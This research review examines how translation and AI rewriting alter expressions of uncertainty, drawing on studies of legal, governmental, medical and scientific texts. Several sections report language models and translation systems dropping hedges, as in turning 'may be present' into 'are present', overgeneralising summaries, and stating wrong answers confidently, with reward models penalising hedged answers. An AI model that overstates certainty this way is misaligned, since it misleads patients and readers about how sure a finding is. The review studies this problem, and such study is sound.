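Budescu recommends putting a numerical range beside every likelihood phrase, and Harris and colleagues agree. Part of the argument also applies to AI-generated advice, although none of these studies tested medical advice or showed readers text from a chatbot, whose hedges they might interpret differently.

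Digits seem to survive translation fairly well. The 2019 emergency instruction, for example, lost the name Valium but kept every number. Figures also help readers notice a bad translation. If the Chinese climate summary had printed "不可能 (0–33%)" in its sentence about 2°C, readers would have seen that "impossible" could not be right. For the fever patient, "this is probably viral (about 60–80% of cases like yours)" would still convey the doctor's meaning if the translation used 可能, or even if it dropped "probably".

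Numbers can also change what readers attend to. In a 2025 paper, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested 4,150 people, mainly UK residents, on climate forecasts in eight experiments. Participants read "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" as similar probabilities, around 20%. But when they had to explain the forecast, 97% chose a reason why the event would *not* happen after reading "unlikely", compared with 20% after "a small possibility". A range of 10–33%, like "a small possibility", directed attention to what might happen. The researchers also describe an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability".

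A return precaution, which tells a patient when to seek care again, works only if the patient keeps the dangerous possibility in mind. "Meningitis is unlikely" may reassure a parent too much, while "there is a small chance of meningitis" gives the parent a reason to watch for symptoms. A translator could swap one phrase for the other without changing the probability, so measuring changes in certainty in percentage points would miss the difference.

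The most serious objection is that the writer may have no basis for a number. Climate scientists can often draw on models and formal estimates, but a doctor who writes "probably viral" at the end of a shift may have no figure in mind. Budescu notes that most people avoid precise numbers because they imply false precision. A range reduces this problem, but it can still be invented. Language models are a particular worry because they can produce a percentage on request and are often overconfident, and even a perfect translation would preserve that overconfidence.

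Patients may also misunderstand percentages. "A 70% chance that this is viral" might mean that 70 in 100 similar patients have a virus, but someone could take it to mean that the illness is 70% viral. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both. Even when the range was printed in the sentence, 60% of answers in the 2014 study didn't match it. Budescu told SciDev.Net that some participants may have let their own opinions about the climate influence their estimates. Patients also have opinions about their own illnesses, probably stronger ones.

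Another possible remedy is to change the definitions to fit the way people already use the words. Budescu and other colleagues derived new boundaries from American readers' everyday use of the four phrases and applied them to the answers of British and Australian readers. About 40% of the answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. This approach is harder to extend across languages because boundaries that suit "likely" in English would not suit 可能. A hospital would need either separate ranges for each language or different words chosen by testing them on speakers.

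A sensible compromise is to add numbers for measured frequencies, such as how often a drug causes a rash, and to leave a doctor's unquantified judgement in words. The IPCC's guidance similarly reserves likelihood for findings that authors can quantify and uses the confidence scale for others. A chatbot should give a percentage for a diagnosis only if someone has checked its calibration.

Numbers also have qualifiers that a translation could drop. Changing "less than 10%" to "10%" would remove a limit, just as losing "up to" does in a dose. A percentage could not have helped with "hold the kidney medicine", because that instruction contains no probability.

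## Hedging words in human and machine translations of the same texts

Researchers also study translated hedges by counting them. They list words that express certainty, search for them in large collections of text, and compare translations with their originals or with similar texts first written in the language of the translation. Human translators also lose hedges, so the counts that cover their work give a baseline for judging machines. The counts don't measure harm, and none of the texts is advice.

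### Court judgments from Hong Kong

Judges in Hong Kong write in English or Chinese, and court translators translate some of the Chinese judgments into English. *Epistemic modality in translated and non-translated English court judgments of Hong Kong* (Su, Liu and Cheung, 2023) compares 200 of these translations with 200 judgments written in English, all from the High Court between 2000 and 2020. The researchers counted expressions of certainty or doubt, such as "may", "it seems that" and "I have no doubt", and checked the context to exclude other uses, such as "must" for an obligation.

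The translations had about 20% fewer of these expressions. The table gives the number per million words.

| Strength | Typical meaning | Written in English | Translated from Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Possibly | 1,338 | 1,222 |
| Middle | Probably | 2,486 | 1,671 |
| High | Certainly | 1,029 | 968 |
| All | | 4,853 | 3,862 |

Most of the shortfall is in the middle of the scale. "It seems that" appeared 194 times per million words in the English originals and 25 times in the translations, and "probably" fell from 70 to 25. "Might" was more common in the translations. The paper also reports a significant difference for the strongest expressions, but its counts are close enough that the gap could easily be due to chance.

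The two sets cover different cases, so the gap doesn't show that translators removed anything. Su and colleagues think much of the gap comes from the Chinese judgments, which are terse and rarely use the noun for "possibility". "Possibility" and its plural appear 56 times in the English originals and never in the translations.

In one clear example of an omission, a judge had written in Chinese that a defendant's evidence "appeared" inherently incredible. The translator left out "appeared", so the translation presented the judge's impression as a finding.

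### Reports by the Chinese government and the United Nations

Counting omissions requires comparing the source with its translation. Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *Hedges in Bidirectional Translations of Publicity-Oriented Documents*, matched the Chinese government's annual work reports with their official English translations. For English-to-Chinese translation, they used the United Nations' annual reports and the official Chinese versions.

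| Reports | Hedges in original | Hedges in translation | Omitted | Added | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, 2000–2004 | 217 | 249 | 3 | 18 | 19 |
| Chinese government, 2018–2022 | 373 | 437 | 5 | 42 | 32 |
| United Nations, 2018–2022 | 331 | 324 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The categories don't add up exactly to the totals, but the discrepancies are small. In all three sets, the translators omitted only about 1% or 2% of the hedges. When they translated into English, they added far more hedges than they omitted.

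The English versions of the earlier government reports contain more hedges than the Chinese originals, but fewer per 1,000 words (3.47, compared with 5.13 in Chinese), because they have about 70% more words as the software counts them. Looking only at density would therefore suggest that hedging decreased in translation.

Some changes look deliberate. In 2003 the Chinese text described past efforts to correct bad practices in "the departments and trades", while the English version had "some departments and trades". In 2018 a budget of "more than 30 billion yuan" became "around 30 billion yuan", which removed the minimum. Jiang and Zhang attribute such choices to translators protecting the government's image and avoiding commitments it might not meet.

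One of the seven omissions in the UN reports made a claim stronger. In the English text, violence linked to organised crime "can derail" peace efforts, but Jiang and Zhang translate the Chinese back as "will derail". The Chinese verb, 会 (*huì*), can also describe what tends to happen, so "will" may exaggerate the change.

The study's definition of a hedge is broad enough to include "based on" and "in accordance with", which usually express no doubt. The number of hedges in the English government reports rose from 249 to 437 between the two periods, and 149 of the extra 188 were "based on" or compounds such as "market-based". Words like "some", "can" and "may" became slightly rarer. The low omission rate is therefore only a rough guide to how often translation drops "probably" from a diagnosis.

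### Abstracts from Chinese medical journals

*Interactional metadiscourse in translated and non-translated medical research article abstracts* (Liu, Yin and Cheung, 2024) compared 1,000 English abstracts translated from Chinese journals with 1,000 from leading English-language journals. The translated abstracts averaged 5.59 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 10.15 in the others. "May" and "could" made up 41% of the hedges in the translations and 16% in the abstracts written in English.

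Again, the source texts seem to explain most of the gap. Liu and colleagues searched the Chinese abstracts and found 可能 ("possible" or "probable") 112 times, a word for "about" 14 times, and few other hedges. The English translations contain 810 hedges, so the translators probably added more than they dropped.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the translations are more assertive, because they averaged 10.17 boosters per 1,000 words, compared with 8.07 in the English originals. But 753 of the 1,043 boosters in the translations are the word "significantly", which in a medical abstract is usually used for the result of a statistical test. Without that word, the translations have fewer boosters per word than the originals.

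### Google Translate on press conferences and novels

*Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) compares human and machine translations of the same Russian texts. The texts were press conferences that Russian presidents gave at G8 and G20 summits between 2000 and 2015, and three nineteenth-century novels by Dostoevsky, Lermontov and Pushkin. The researchers took a published human translation of each text, made another with Google Translate, and counted words from lists of positive, negative and certainty-related vocabulary.

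Google used a narrower range of certainty words than the human translators and repeated them more often. The difference was statistically significant in the novels, where there was enough text to test it. The human translators used a slightly wider range than the Russian authors had.

Comstock and colleagues think this happens because Google keeps using the most common translation, while a person looks for the synonym that fits each context. That would fit the earlier German example, in which Fairseq translated both "could" and "might" as *können*.

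They also compared the versions of Lermontov's novel using general scores of similarity in meaning. The human translation scored closer to the Russian, but the scores did not reveal that the certainty vocabulary had narrowed. Anyaegbuna and colleagues used the same general type of score, LaBSE, to test newer models on vaccine leaflets.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The press conferences contain at most about 12,000 Russian words, and some totals in the paper's tables don't match their rows, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The word lists ignore context, so "may" in the sense of permission could count as a certainty word. Literary translators also have a reason to vary their vocabulary that medical translators don't. In the last period of press conferences, certainty words rose substantially in Google's version, so its translation evidently did not reduce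 them everywhere. The researchers say this rise could misrepresent the original.

### How repetition can erase differences in certainty

Suppose a doctor writes that a rash is "almost certainly" harmless (95% likely), a fever is "probably" viral (70%) and a cough is "possibly" asthma (30%). A translation uses the same word for all three, and the patient takes it to mean 65%.

The translation still contains three certainty words, and the average confidence is still (95 + 70 + 30) ÷ 3 = 65. But the patient now thinks asthma is more than twice as likely as the doctor does, and can't tell that the doctor is surest about the rash. Repeating the word a fourth time would raise the count without restoring any of this information.

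A smaller vocabulary can be harmless or useful. Replacing both "seems" and "appears" with "seems" changes very little, and the climate panel limits its authors to seven likelihood phrases so that each has a fixed meaning. A translator who varies hedges for style may suggest differences that the writer didn't intend. A smaller vocabulary does harm when it merges words of different strengths, but Comstock and colleagues didn't measure strength.

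### DeepL and the French for "may"

*Post-Editing Neural MT in Medical LSP* (Martikainen, 2019) offers a clearer example of such a merger. It examined 109 summaries of research by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. DeepL, a neural machine translation system, had translated them from English into French, and master's students in translation had corrected the results.

French can translate "may" with the indicative *peut* or the more tentative conditional *pourrait*. DeepL used the indicative for 348 of the 391 uses of "may" (89%). Human translators used it in 54% of cases in a larger collection of Cochrane abstracts. *Modal markers as potential sources of interpretation bias in translated medical abstracts*, which draws on an earlier collection, reports 49%.

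In statements about treatment benefits, DeepL also translated every "can" as a form of *peut*. "This treatment can improve pain" and "this treatment may improve pain" would therefore usually have the same French translation, although the first is a firmer claim.

DeepL also strengthened negative findings. In one summary, a trial "did not show any difference" between a drug and a placebo, but DeepL wrote that it showed *aucune différence* ("no difference"). This could make a lack of evidence sound like evidence that the drug doesn't work. DeepL used the stronger negative in 56% of such sentences, while human translators used it in about 28%. In another summary, DeepL translated "There is evidence that" as *Il est prouvé que* ("It is proven that") in a claim that honey helps burns heal faster.

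French readers mostly noticed differences like these. In a survey of 147 people, 69% of responses rated the wording Martikainen considered too strong as more affirmative than a closer translation. But 12% rated the two as equal and 9% rated the closer translation as more affirmative, so *peut* won't mislead every reader.

The students rarely corrected the problem, even though their course covered it about halfway through. They changed "may" from the indicative to the conditional only seven times. Of the 218 strengthened negatives, they softened six, and they made another six negatives stronger than DeepL had. This is more direct evidence than the Boston post-editing study provides that a reviewer can improve a translation without correcting how certain it sounds. The students were mostly new to medical translation, though, and a professional told to check hedges might do better.

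The human and machine figures come from different sets of abstracts, and DeepL has changed since 2019. But the large gap between 54% and 89% suggests that a translation system can exaggerate a habit human translators already have.

### Hesitation in speech translation

Speakers also express doubt through pauses and corrections, which word lists miss. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (August 2026), Züfle, Teleki and colleagues tested systems that translate spoken English into written text in eight languages. The 80 excerpts they used came from recorded phone conversations and were full of disfluencies such as "uh", "you know", false starts and self-corrections.

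Almost every system kept the meaning better than it kept the disfluencies. Human reviewers marked errors in the output of four systems, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found 1,098 places where a system had deleted a disfluency and 446 where it had added one or used the wrong type. Asking for disfluencies in the prompt usually helped Gemini but made Llama, an open model, worse in some languages.

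Whether deleting a hesitation hides doubt depends on why the speaker hesitated. A patient who says "I took, uh, six tablets" may be struggling to remember the number or just planning the sentence. In "four, no, six tablets", the correction suggests the number needs checking. A translation that says only "six tablets" keeps the patient's final answer but omits the correction.

Many hesitations probably have nothing to do with doubt. Züfle and colleagues found that disfluencies most often came after a word like "and" or "but" and before the subject of the next clause, where a speaker would be planning what to say. People also say "uh" to keep their turn in a conversation. For live captions, a fluent translation is often better because it is easier to read.

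Some fillers signal uncertainty about wording rather than facts. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) treats "like" before a quotation as a hedge because it marks the wording as inexact. If a patient says "the doctor was like, take two a day", a translation that drops "like" could make a rough memory of the dose look like a direct quotation.

Züfle and colleagues asked people to name the speakers' emotions, not to judge their certainty. Raters agreed less when the disfluencies were present (61%) than when they read a cleaned-up transcript (67%). So people differ over what a hesitation means even without translation. When a dose is at stake, asking the patient to confirm the number is safer than relying on a translated hesitation such as "uh".

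### Evidence on language models

The closest study of a general language model again uses Hong Kong judgments. *Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts* (Su, Kwok and Liu, 2026) compares GPT-4's translations of 50 judgments with those by human translators. It covers expressions of certainty, permission and obligation.

GPT-4 kept the basic pattern but changed the type, strength or orientation of these expressions more often than the human translators did. Orientation is how openly the writer takes responsibility for a view, as in "I think" rather than "it is likely". GPT-4 also used less varied wording, as Comstock and colleagues found with Google Translate, so this narrowing isn't limited to systems built only for translation. Because a change in strength can make a judgment sound either more or less certain, the higher number of changes doesn't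 mean that GPT-4 made the judgments sound more certain.

No published study appears to have counted hedges in advice translated by a current language model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and judgments are a different kind of text from advice. Newer models could well translate "may" better than DeepL did in 2019, especially if prompted to preserve uncertainty. But they also learn from human translations, and the translators of Cochrane abstracts chose the firmer French form about half the time.

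## Language models that rewrite English text with more certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'*, published in June 2026, provides the fullest evidence on what recent language models do to hedges. It tested rewriting in English, so its percentages are not error rates for translation, but the same kinds of model also translate.

Rewriting changed the certainty of 12.5% to 38% of sentences from radiology reports and 37.5% to 75% of sentences from scientific papers, depending on the model and task. Most models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain.

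### How the researchers measured certainty

The measure starts from an imaginary function, c, that gives any text a score from 0 (no certainty) to 1 (complete certainty). The certainty shift for one rewrite is then:

δ = c(output) − c(source)

The change in certainty, δ, is the rewrite's score minus the source's. If "this is probably viral" scores 0.7 and a model rewrites it as "this is viral", which scores 1, δ is +0.3. A positive δ means the rewrite is more certain than the source, and a negative δ means it is less certain. The main result for each model is the share of its outputs with a nonzero δ. This measures how often certainty changed but not by how much, so replacing "probably" with "very probably" counts the same as replacing it with "certainly".

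The researchers never calculated c. They tried programs that score one text at a time, but these barely registered increases in certainty. One program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" a conclusion, so the score had almost no room to rise when the wording became "strongly support".

The researchers showed GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, the source and the rewrite together, without saying which was which. They asked it which text presented its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". Models used as judges can favour a text because of its position, so the researchers asked twice, with the order reversed the second time. They kept the weaker answer if both answers picked the same text with different strength, and counted the pair as unchanged if the answers contradicted each other.

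To check the judge, they had 129 people in the United States compare pairs of texts in the same way. Agreement among these people was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded surer. GPT-5.4 mini still matched the group's average opinion better than the typical participant did (a correlation of 0.47 versus 0.34). It is therefore a reasonable guide to how sure a large set of sentences would sound to readers, but its judgment of any single sentence is weak evidence.

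The judge can also label two texts as different in certainty when they were written to be equally certain. In a preliminary test, an earlier version did this for 13 of 100 pairs. Some of those differences may have been real, because the researchers also disagreed with each other about such pairs. But if the judge labels about 13% of a model's rewrites as different, the model may not be changing certainty much. The judge was more accurate on pairs with a deliberate change, correctly identifying 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases.

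### Results for a single rewrite

The main tests used 397 single-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased both kinds of sentence. They also rewrote the science sentences in the style of a New York Times journalist and simplified the radiology sentences.

The first four columns of figures show the percentage of outputs with changed certainty. The last two show how many times a model raised certainty for each time it lowered it.

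| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Raised per lowered, science | Raised per lowered, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
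| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In one radiology example, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size." The rewrite dropped the hedge and the detail that the heart was at the upper end of normal. In another, a radiologist gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

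The upward tendency had exceptions. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered the certainty of science sentences about equally often, and Llama lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it. The radiology result depends on the judge, however. When the researchers scored the outputs again with an older type of program, trained on people's ratings of scientific findings, Llama raised certainty in 11.8% of its radiology paraphrases and lowered it in 1.2%.

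Hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it, which could by itself make rewrites tend toward greater certainty. To test this, the researchers compared the least certain quarter of the science sentences with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain group, while the models lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain group. Claude Haiku and Gemini also raised certainty in about 20% of the already confident sentences. For instance, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

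Most of the changes were slight. When the researchers counted only rewrites judged "clearly" more or "clearly" less certain, the rates for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases. The lower figures are probably closer to the share of rewrites that would change a patient's decision, although even a slight change could matter to a patient who was already undecided.

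Shortening explains some of the increases, because deleting "may" or "the evidence suggests" makes a sentence shorter and more certain. But several models still raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

Science sentences changed more often than radiology sentences. The researchers suggest that similar scientific claims may have appeared in the models' training data, and that the models fall back on that familiar wording. The prompts may also have contributed. The prompt for paraphrasing science told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which encourages them to replace a word like "may". The prompt for paraphrasing radiology had no such instruction, and the simplification prompt told models to preserve all clinical information. The study therefore can't show that models are naturally more careful with medical text.

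### Larger models and longer texts

To save money, the researchers tested larger models only on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which each model raised or lowered certainty.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology: raised | Radiology: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
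| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger models did better in some cases. In news rewriting, the total share of changed sentences fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 67% for Sonnet and 56% for Opus. But the full GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest version, and in radiology the three Claude models had almost the same rate.

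The direction of the change in certainty also varied. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it when rewriting news, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it slightly more often than it raised it in radiology sentences. So the tendency to raise certainty is common but not universal, and a hospital can't assume its own model has it. All of these models have successors as of December 2026.

GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest totals, but it was also the judge, so the scoring may have been biased towards its own writing. The older scoring program ranked the three GPT models in the same order, which makes this bias less likely.

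When the models rewrote whole documents, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in research abstracts, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In the findings sections of radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences. These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences because the judge first had to match each claim with its counterpart in the rewrite, and the researchers haven't checked that step against human readers.

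### Five rewrites in a row

The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times, and compared every version with the original. Most of the changes to science sentences happened in the first rewrite, and the rates then levelled off.

In radiology, the share of sentences that became more certain grew with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed roughly flat for all the models. Sentences that had become more certain rarely went back, while those that had become less certain were more likely to switch direction later.

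In one chain of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", which removed the doubt. A reviewer comparing each version only with the one before it might accept the change from "could" to "may", because the two count as equivalent in the translation test set *ACES*.

Radiology sentences may be more prone to losing hedges because they contain more of them. The radiology sources had 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the science sentences. The researchers say this difference may contribute, but they do not claim to have shown that it does.

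### Asking a model to keep the certainty

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to change the text's degree of certainty. The researchers tested this on the science sentences by adding three instructions, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate (invent content), and preserve the degree of certainty.

With all three instructions, the share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news rewrites that did so fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The first two instructions reduced the number of changes, but those that remained still tended to increase certainty. Only the instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases.

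That balance does not help an individual reader much, because opposite errors cancel out only on average. The researchers suggest giving models examples of faithful rewrites, or using a second program to reject rewrites that change the certainty, but they didn't test either method.

Other work suggests that models follow such instructions imperfectly. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked only to correct the grammar of human-written essays still changed the essays' meaning significantly.

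Asking a model for accuracy can even make it overgeneralize more often. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original English texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about the patients in one trial that became a statement about patients in general. Like dropping a hedge, this removes a limit on the claim. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with just asking for a summary. Among ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts, 65% had broad conclusions after the simple request and 80% after the request for accuracy, compared with 20% of the abstracts themselves.

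Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, had different effects in two studies. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the lowest temperature. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, always choosing the most likely word increased the number of changes in certainty, mostly towards greater certainty. Perhaps the most likely wording of a claim is often the unhedged one, so choosing it would preserve the facts but not the hedges. The two studies used different models and measures, so this explanation is only a guess.

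### Why certainty tends to rise

Models may add certainty because they imitate the conventions of the texts they learned from. Science journalists often replace cautious wording with firm wording, and models asked to write news did the same. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed "These studies provide evidence that" to "Scientists have discovered that". But certainty differed from the source in only 23.9% of human-written news texts about the same findings, about half the rate of the best of the five main models. The comparison is loose because the journalists had more context and different goals. Imitating journalism also can't explain why models changed certainty when they were only paraphrasing.

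Another possible cause is training on human preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose hedged answers less often, the language model learns to avoid hedges.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied models from 2023 and earlier. When answering questions, versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without preference training used more hedges than boosters (expressions of certainty), while versions with it used more boosters than hedges. One widely available reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers with boosters 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86.

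The people whose choices trained that reward model were biased against hedges, which appeared in 5.0% of the answers they rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. They did not favour boosters, which were also slightly more common in the rejected answers. The reward model seems to have learned a much stronger bias against hedges than theirs. Training a language model with it would therefore encourage deleting "probably" more than adding "definitely".

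Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI system's answers to obscure questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer. The participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings with boosters (words that add certainty). They chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

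Newer reward models still penalise hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model on a standard ranking, by adding phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

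Fein and colleagues also identified the pattern of activity inside the reward models that distinguished hedged from direct answers, and subtracted it before the models scored the answers. This significantly reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models with little loss of general accuracy, so the bias can be at least partly corrected.

But these experiments involved answering questions, where no source text sets the level of certainty as it does in rewriting. Preference training also can't fully explain the increase in certainty, since GPT-5.4 has presumably had such training too, yet it lowered certainty more often than it raised it when writing news.

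*From 'May' to 'Is'* found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1) between how far models said they supported or opposed a scientific claim and how they changed its certainty. This gives little support to a third possibility, that models strengthen the claims they agree with and weaken those they doubt. Genre and preference training remain plausible explanations, but nobody has yet separated their effects on rewriting.

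### Chains of translations

Researchers have also tested repeated translation, but they measured facts and wording rather than certainty. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024), translate 450 English book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles into another language and back, up to 100 times. To measure accuracy, a program split each returned text into statements and checked them against the original.

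Accuracy fell with repeated translation, and how fast it fell depended heavily on the language. On news articles, Llama's accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When the chain ran through four languages and used both models, only about 5% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds. Low temperature settings and stricter instructions slowed the decline.

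In one of their examples, the original sentence reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell from the vehicle and wrecked a car "worth £50,000". After two round trips through Thai, Llama had added a qualifier, making the car "worth up to £50,000". By the tenth, the qualifier was gone and the text described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine.

Advice is not normally translated 100 times, and newer models translate much better. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translated 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. Gemini 3 Flash produced an acceptable result 97% of the time when all four languages had plenty of training data, but only 59% when the chain included languages such as Amharic or Guarani.

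These scores don't rule out lost hedges. The grading deducted five points for a major change in meaning, and a text could lose 20 of its 100 points and still pass, so an otherwise perfect text that lost "probably" would count as acceptable.

Some sentences also deteriorate quickly whichever system translates them, according to *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025). It would be useful in a medical setting to know whether hedged sentences are among them, but the study did not examine hedges separately.

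A language model may change the same sentence differently each time it translates it. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) repeatedly translated single sentences out of English and back. When its word choices included some randomness, GPT-4o mini produced many more different versions than Google Translate, which nearly always translates a given sentence the same way. A hospital could therefore test a language model once and find that it keeps "probably", but a patient could later receive a translation of the same sentence without it.

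### From rewriting to translation

The findings on rewriting apply most directly when a model does more than translate. If a clinician asks for discharge instructions "in simple Spanish", the model has to simplify as well as translate, and simplifying is one of the tasks in which models changed the certainty of English radiology sentences. Similarly, a chatbot that summarises an English leaflet before translating it might turn "may cause drowsiness" into "causes drowsiness" in the summary.

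Plain translation is likely to change hedges less than paraphrasing does. A model that paraphrases has to find new words in the same language, so it must replace "may" or restructure the sentence, while a translator can use the nearest equivalent, which is often standard. Skorobogat and colleagues found that models told to translate faithfully reproduced awkward phrasing instead of improving it, which should also help keep hedges intact.

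However, translation creates problems that rewriting in English does not, such as how to render *müssen nicht* or a Chinese word that covers everything from "possible" to "probable". A model with no tendency to raise certainty could still raise it in one language and lower it in another because of the words available. DeepL's tendency to use the firmer French form of "may" shows that translation can raise certainty, but DeepL in 2019 was a specialised translation system, so the cause may not be the same in a general language model.

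If models drop hedges because of preference training, they could well drop them in translation too, since the same trained model both rewrites English and translates. The changes in strength in GPT-4's translations of Hong Kong judgments are consistent with this, but they don't show a tendency towards greater certainty.

The figures are not evidence that 20% of translated radiology sentences become more certain, or that the share doubles after five translations. A system that translates a patient's question into English and the answer back is not repeatedly rewriting one text, because the question and the answer are different texts. Repeated rewriting is more like what happens to a leaflet that one program summarises, another translates and a third simplifies, since the same warning passes through all three steps.

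An instruction to preserve certainty is worth adding to a translation prompt. It takes little effort, and in English rewrites it reduced the number of changes in certainty and removed most of the tendency to increase it. But about 40% of the English science rewrites still changed the level of certainty, so a hospital that adds the instruction would also need to compare the translated hedges with the originals.

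## Chatbots answering in several languages: confidence expressed and confidence understood

Even without a translation layer, a multilingual chatbot can mislead patients about how sure it is. The model may sound surer in one language than in another, and readers of different languages may read different levels of confidence into similar phrases. Two recent studies measured both effects, one across five languages and the other across seven. Both used exam or trivia questions, not requests for medical advice.

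### What GPT-4o wrote in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The questions came from MMLU, an English test covering 57 subjects. The Japanese version was a machine translation that people had checked, and the researchers used Google Translate for the French, German and Mandarin versions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, dates from May 2024 and is now several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

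Models rarely express their confidence in words unless asked. Rathi and colleagues therefore included ten sample answers in each prompt, five certain and five uncertain, using phrases supplied by speakers of the language. Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases on a seven-point scale, which the researchers reduced to weak, moderate and strong. In English, "it could be" was rated weak, "it is likely" moderate and "I'm confident it is" strong. The strong phrases are boosters. The researchers call only the weak ones hedges, although "likely" also lowers certainty.

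| Language | All answers: wrong | Answers with a confidence phrase | Strongly worded answers: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 29% | 11% |
| French | 24% | 89% | 16% |
| German | 22% | 55% | 15% |
| Japanese | 23% | 77% | 15% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 23% | 18% |

GPT-4o made fewer errors when it used a booster than it did overall, so its boosters were somewhat informative. But answers with boosters were still wrong about one time in nine in English and nearly one in five in Mandarin, too often for a reader to treat them as near-certain. Much of the difference between the two languages probably comes from GPT-4o's lower overall accuracy in Mandarin, which may be partly due to the machine-translated questions. On average, 49% of the strongly worded answers from the smaller of the two Llama 3.1 models were wrong. Both Llama models were about as accurate when they hedged as when they sounded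 certain, so a reader could not judge an answer's accuracy from its wording.

The mix of phrases also varied by language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's confidence phrases were hedges, compared with about 4% in English. Boosters made up 42% of the phrases in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. The prompts contained equal numbers of certain and uncertain examples in every language, so they can't easily explain the imbalance.

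These shares exclude answers in which GPT-4o did not follow the instruction to include a confidence phrase. Most of its English and Mandarin answers had none. Among all answers, about 45% of those in Japanese contained a hedge, and about 19% of those in Mandarin contained a booster. Answers without a confidence phrase are no safer than answers with boosters, because people rely on them even more.

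The pattern broadly matches how people write. According to the research Rathi and colleagues review, Japanese speakers routinely hedge, while German and Mandarin speakers use more boosters. In *To hedge or not to hedge*, Kranich (2011) found that German popular science articles used words like "might" and "perhaps" much less often than English ones, and favoured "probably" more.

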